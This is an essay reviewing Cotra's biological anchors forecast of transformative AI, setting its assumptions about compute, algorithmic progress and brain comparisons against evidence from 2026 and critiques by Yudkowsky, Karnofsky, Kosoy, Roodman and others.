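Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found explains only part of the error. Their 16-month halving time amounts to 1.7-fold a year, which would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The larger problem was that they measured progress on matching AlexNet, which was an easy task by 2019. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured pace can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. Davidson (2026) also points out, in *Do scale-dependent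 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, that some methods save little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so progress measured on small models can understate progress at the frontier. At a threefold gain each year, methods had improved about 700-fold by late 2026, which already exceeds the hundredfold limit Cotra set on improvement over the whole century for her two smallest anchors.

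The model's stated uncertainty did not cover this mistake. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told Filan that errors from outside the model were probably smaller than the uncertainty inside it. But the model's range covered only the total computation required. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that the model used fixed values for rates such as the price halving time, which made its forecast overconfident.

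Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Entering Epoch AI's growth rates moves the central date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the effective compute required for it from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP gives 2032 on its own. The two changes together give late 2028, and averaging over more and less optimistic scenarios gives about 2030. Alexander reports the 2030 date but mentions only the first change.

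### Training runs and forecasts in late 2026

Spending has kept up with Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Most of this money goes to serving customers and running experiments. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If that share also holds for Anthropic, its largest training run would cost around $2 billion, close to the $1.4 billion that Cotra's trend gives for 2026.

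The leading companies rarely publish how much computation a training run used, so the size of the largest runs has to be extrapolated. Crox puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs have since grown four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI had measured, they now use between 5 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so to compare these runs with them we multiply by the 700-fold gain in efficiency, which gives roughly 5 × 10^30 FLOP. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, about half the short-horizon median of 10^31, and nearly four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. If this adjusted figure grows 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the medium-horizon median in less than four years.

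That extrapolation may be too high for the years up to 2025 and too low for 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluation organisation METR. In their fit, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

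In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and progress will not continue at the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of text is small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison. Loss also does not capture much of the progress. It barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about later training and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

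Better evidence of a lasting change comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company and found that its models' capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. It attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing AI research, though the public version of its report omits much of the evidence. In his central scenario, even Crox had expected AI to barely affect the overall pace in 2026.

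Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, works out what this implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so in a simple economic model their own work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate of the current speed-up to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

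Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She does not give a new median, but the extrapolated date is much earlier than 2050, and it depends on a feedback loop that her 2020 model did not include. Earlier in the year, in February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a more cautious forecast in METR's *Notes*, based on a simple model in which AI is doing 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

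### The required total

Researchers can check growth rates against chip sales, company accounts and repeated training experiments, but they can't check how much computation a transformative AI needs, because nobody has knowingly trained one. Crox's lower requirement starts from his guess that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then extrapolated to 100% using Davidson's estimate of the gap between the two levels. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible for the starting figure and admitted that it was hard to ground in data.

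Alexander thinks the evidence already rules out the short-horizon anchor, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds but have not transformed the economy. But the anchor's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, and a finished model may be able to do much longer tasks. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, as Cotra thought they might, a model trained mostly with quick feedback could still be transformative. It is similarly hard to infer a model's capabilities from its pretraining loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

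The faster effective compute grows, the less this uncertainty affects the date. Effective compute would take almost 18 years to cross the gap between the short- and long-horizon medians if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but about seven years if it grew 10.7-fold.

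## Did Cotra's method repeat Moravec's mistake?

Yudkowsky wrote his December 2021 dialogue mainly against Cotra's report and used Moravec's forecast as a precedent. He argues that both forecasts start from a biological quantity that has almost no bearing on when AI will arrive, so a better estimate of that quantity cannot improve the forecast. This argument does not depend on whether Moravec predicted humanlike AI by 2010.

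### Three unknowns and one graph

Yudkowsky argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. The available power rises every year while the amount needed falls as knowledge grows, and AI becomes possible once there is enough power to meet the need. That is enough to predict that someone will eventually build AI, but predicting when requires all three quantities, and only the first has a history that anyone can extend with much confidence. The brain provides a single data point, which is how much computation evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

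Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He expects them to use computation in very different ways too, and thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

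Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power were related to AI's abilities as computation is. In the reply, which Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, he says AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, reach insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

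Events have supported half of this reply. AI has kept improving as effective compute has grown, so computation is a useful measure of progress. But it doesn't necessarily show how far AI has to go. The estimate of the brain's computing power helps with that only if future algorithms turn computation into ability about as efficiently as brains do. The evidence for this from insects is thin, and Alexander could not work out what a StarCraft program and a honeybee were supposed to be equally good at.

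### The missing training phase

In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra has corrected Moravec's one obvious mistake, which was to count the computation needed to run a brain but leave out the much larger amount needed to train one.

Yudkowsky replies that this looks obvious only to people who learned about AI after deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took over the field. In 1988, a programmer would write a chess program, perhaps tune a few values, and run it. Researchers could train networks only about three layers deep and had no standard way to turn vastly more computation into better results. Even in 2007, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because a single larger model would not have done better.

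This defence of Moravec is mostly fair. By 1998 he did expect factories to train programs on faster machines, but he had no experiments from which to estimate how much computation that would take.

Yudkowsky also thinks that correcting the last forecaster's omission does little to prevent the next omission. He recalls someone who, around 2006, replaced Moravec's figure with roughly 10^43 operations, the total for all the brains in evolutionary history, and believed this fixed the problem. Researchers then found that they could train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors and takes far less computation than repeating evolution. Cotra's brain-sized networks rely on gradient descent, and Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a method that needs even less computation.

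Yudkowsky infers from this that estimates based on current methods will usually be too high. As knowledge accumulates, the computation people need to build an AI should move away from evolution's total and towards that of a single brain. His Open Philanthropy character objects that he cannot call an estimate uninformative and also know which way it is wrong. Yudkowsky grants that there is some justice in this, but replies that the method provides very little information about the date and that he believes on other grounds that 2050 is too late.

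### Can a steady rate stand in for new ideas?

Cotra did allow for better methods. She assumed that the computation required halves every two to three years or so. Yudkowsky tested that rate against the past. It implies that methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006, given 50 times the computation, should be able to match any AI of 2021, which he did not believe.

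In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both sides, defended the emphasis on computation. He argued that the computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. In experiments that ran old and new software on old and new hardware, hardware tended to account for more of the improvement. Extra computation also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments and try methods that previously required too much computation.

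Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that this could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether any reasonable increase in computation would let the search method in older chess programs match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, or let chatbots in the style of the 1960s program Eliza match GPT-3.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested how Shulman could be right anyway. Each algorithm improves with more computation, but the gains eventually shrink. A new algorithm may be only slightly better at the old scale but keep improving well beyond it. If researchers find each new algorithm soon after they have enough computing power to run it, performance rises smoothly with computation, even though no single algorithm could have kept improving that much across the whole range.

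Kosoy replied that this helps some of Cotra's anchors and undermines others. If researchers reliably find good algorithms once the hardware exists, they should be able to match biology with no more computation than biology used, which makes the lifetime and evolution anchors reasonable as upper limits. But Cotra puts 65% of her weight on the three neural network anchors, which assume a brain-sized version of the networks of 2020. If Xu is right, those networks might stop improving long before they reached that size, and the methods that replaced them might need a completely different amount of computation. Xu proposed converting that amount into an equivalent for 2020 methods. Kosoy asked what the conversion could mean if 2020 methods would need an astronomical amount of computation to do the task at all.

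Christiano's chess example shows why whether hardware or algorithms matter more depends on how one measures their contributions. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware seems to matter more. But algorithms matter more for playing at the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware.

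Algorithmic progress was the input Cotra got most wrong. Her main source on it had measured the equivalent of the 1995 case, the computation needed to match an old result. Kosoy and Yudkowsky had therefore found a real weakness, but it did not have the effect Yudkowsky expected. Epoch AI could still measure a fairly steady rate of gains from new methods, but the rate was much higher than Cotra had assumed.

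### An upper limit instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report and still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains that he uses it to set rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive. The report describes one expensive way to build transformative AI, which is to train a very large network by roughly known methods. If that would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford it, and sooner if researchers find a cheaper way. A new paradigm would then be a reason to expect transformative AI before Cotra's dates rather than a reason to discard them.

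Cotra makes this argument too, but she also lists obstacles that her model leaves out, such as a shortage of suitable data or slow safety testing. She decided that the two considerations roughly cancel out and treated her dates as central estimates.

The upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He guessed that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he saw no good reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040.

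So far Karnofsky has been closer on this point. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds no shift as large as the one he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. He counts two breaks in the trends. The first came around 2010, before Cotra wrote, when training runs began to grow faster. The second came around 2024, when the length of the tasks that models could complete began to rise faster as developers let models compute for longer before answering. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, but some of the gain came from this longer computation rather than from larger training runs, which were what Yudkowsky's guess was about.

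Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had argued that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would see that it would take decades and find something faster. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early and credits Yudkowsky's reasoning, though the faster alternative has not appeared. Karnofsky's reading also holds up, because a limit of 2050 is consistent with any earlier date, but for the same reason it helps little in deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045.

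### Kidneys, leaves and machine learning

A reader named David Schneider-Joseph raised a new objection to the step from the brain to a machine, in a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He says that Cotra judged machines to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip with the brain's. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

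His 2.5 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 300, whereas Cotra's model is only ten times as large as the brain. The two numbers probably come from different stages of the same estimate. Cotra's factor of ten combines a penalty of about 100 for human design with a tenfold reduction for a narrower task. Applying the same reduction to 300 would give a factor of 30, well within the margin that Schneider-Joseph quotes.

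The objection matters because Cotra presents her training requirements as those of 2020 and assumes that better methods reduce them after that. If the comparisons are not tied to 2020, the starting year is arbitrary. Someone who made the same adjustment in 2000 and assumed that requirements halve every two years would have estimated a 2020 requirement about 1,000 times lower than Cotra's. The objection does not apply to the number of training samples, which Cotra took partly from machine-learning experiments of the time.

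Alexander came close to this point in 2022, when he noted that the comparisons ranged over five orders of magnitude. He added that solar power had been several orders of magnitude worse than nature's version a few decades earlier and might soon be better. If so, the comparisons change over time, but they change with progress in solar panels, which isn't evidence about AI.

A mistake here would move the forecast date only modestly. In Cotra's formula, making the model ten times larger raises the total training compute about 60-fold. That delays the date by four or five years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and by less than two years at the 10.7-fold rate implied by Epoch AI's measurements.

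### Which assumptions carry the result?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people often use the name for the falling price of computation in general. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that this trend continues. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander never fully understood the objection. He regards the trend as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and thinks the model is still useful for calculating when the required computation becomes affordable.

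Nostalgebraist's point is stronger for the end of the century than for Cotra's median. Between 2025 and 2040, higher spending and better methods each add more than falling prices do. By 2100, both have reached the limits she set, while prices have fallen by more than six orders of magnitude. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, the spending she forecast would buy only about 8 × 10^29 FLOP in 2100, enough for the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors but none of the others. Her probability of almost 80% by 2100 therefore depends heavily on cheaper chips.

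Nostalgebraist also warned, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected to the way Cotra combines her anchors. She averages their probability distributions, giving more weight to the anchors she finds more plausible. Roodman argued that the anchors all estimate the same quantity, so in principle she should multiply the distributions and rescale the result.

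The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor centres on 10^31 FLOP and another on 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging the distributions gives two peaks, one at each anchor's estimate. Multiplying them gives a single narrow peak near 3 × 10^34, which is unlikely under either anchor.

Multiplying makes sense for independent measurements of one thing, such as two weighings of the same parcel. But Cotra's anchors are competing guesses about how training will work, and the short- and long-horizon anchors cannot both be right about the first transformative AI, so averaging is the better rule. Roodman mainly wanted Cotra to look for one account that would reconcile the anchors, and he did not insist on the mathematics. He suggested a two-level model in which each system learns during its training while evolution, or a research team, searches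 for better designs. This model has the advantage of counting the computation that researchers spend on experiments, which Cotra leaves out because she prices only a single final run.

The choice of mixture of anchors matters little for the median date. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

### Always thirty years away

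Yudkowsky also distrusted the date itself. He cited a rule he attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years ahead, and noted that a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits exactly. He suspected that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had allowed the model to produce a date that people find reasonable.

Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found that the trend line did not fit it well and pointed to dates more than thirty years out. When he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

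A weaker version of the rule, in which the expected date moves about a year later every year, fits Moravec better than Cotra. He pushed back his date for cheap hardware between 1998 and 2009, while she moved her median to an earlier year.

The suspicion about adjustable inputs is harder to dismiss. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed faster algorithmic progress but a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset others. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each input he disagreed with in the same spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

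In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of letting badly founded timelines control its funding. He thinks that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo agrees that people often fit models to their intuitions, but says that working through the model changed his mind. Cotra's framework could do that because he could use it to find which inputs he disagreed with, though not to determine whose were right.
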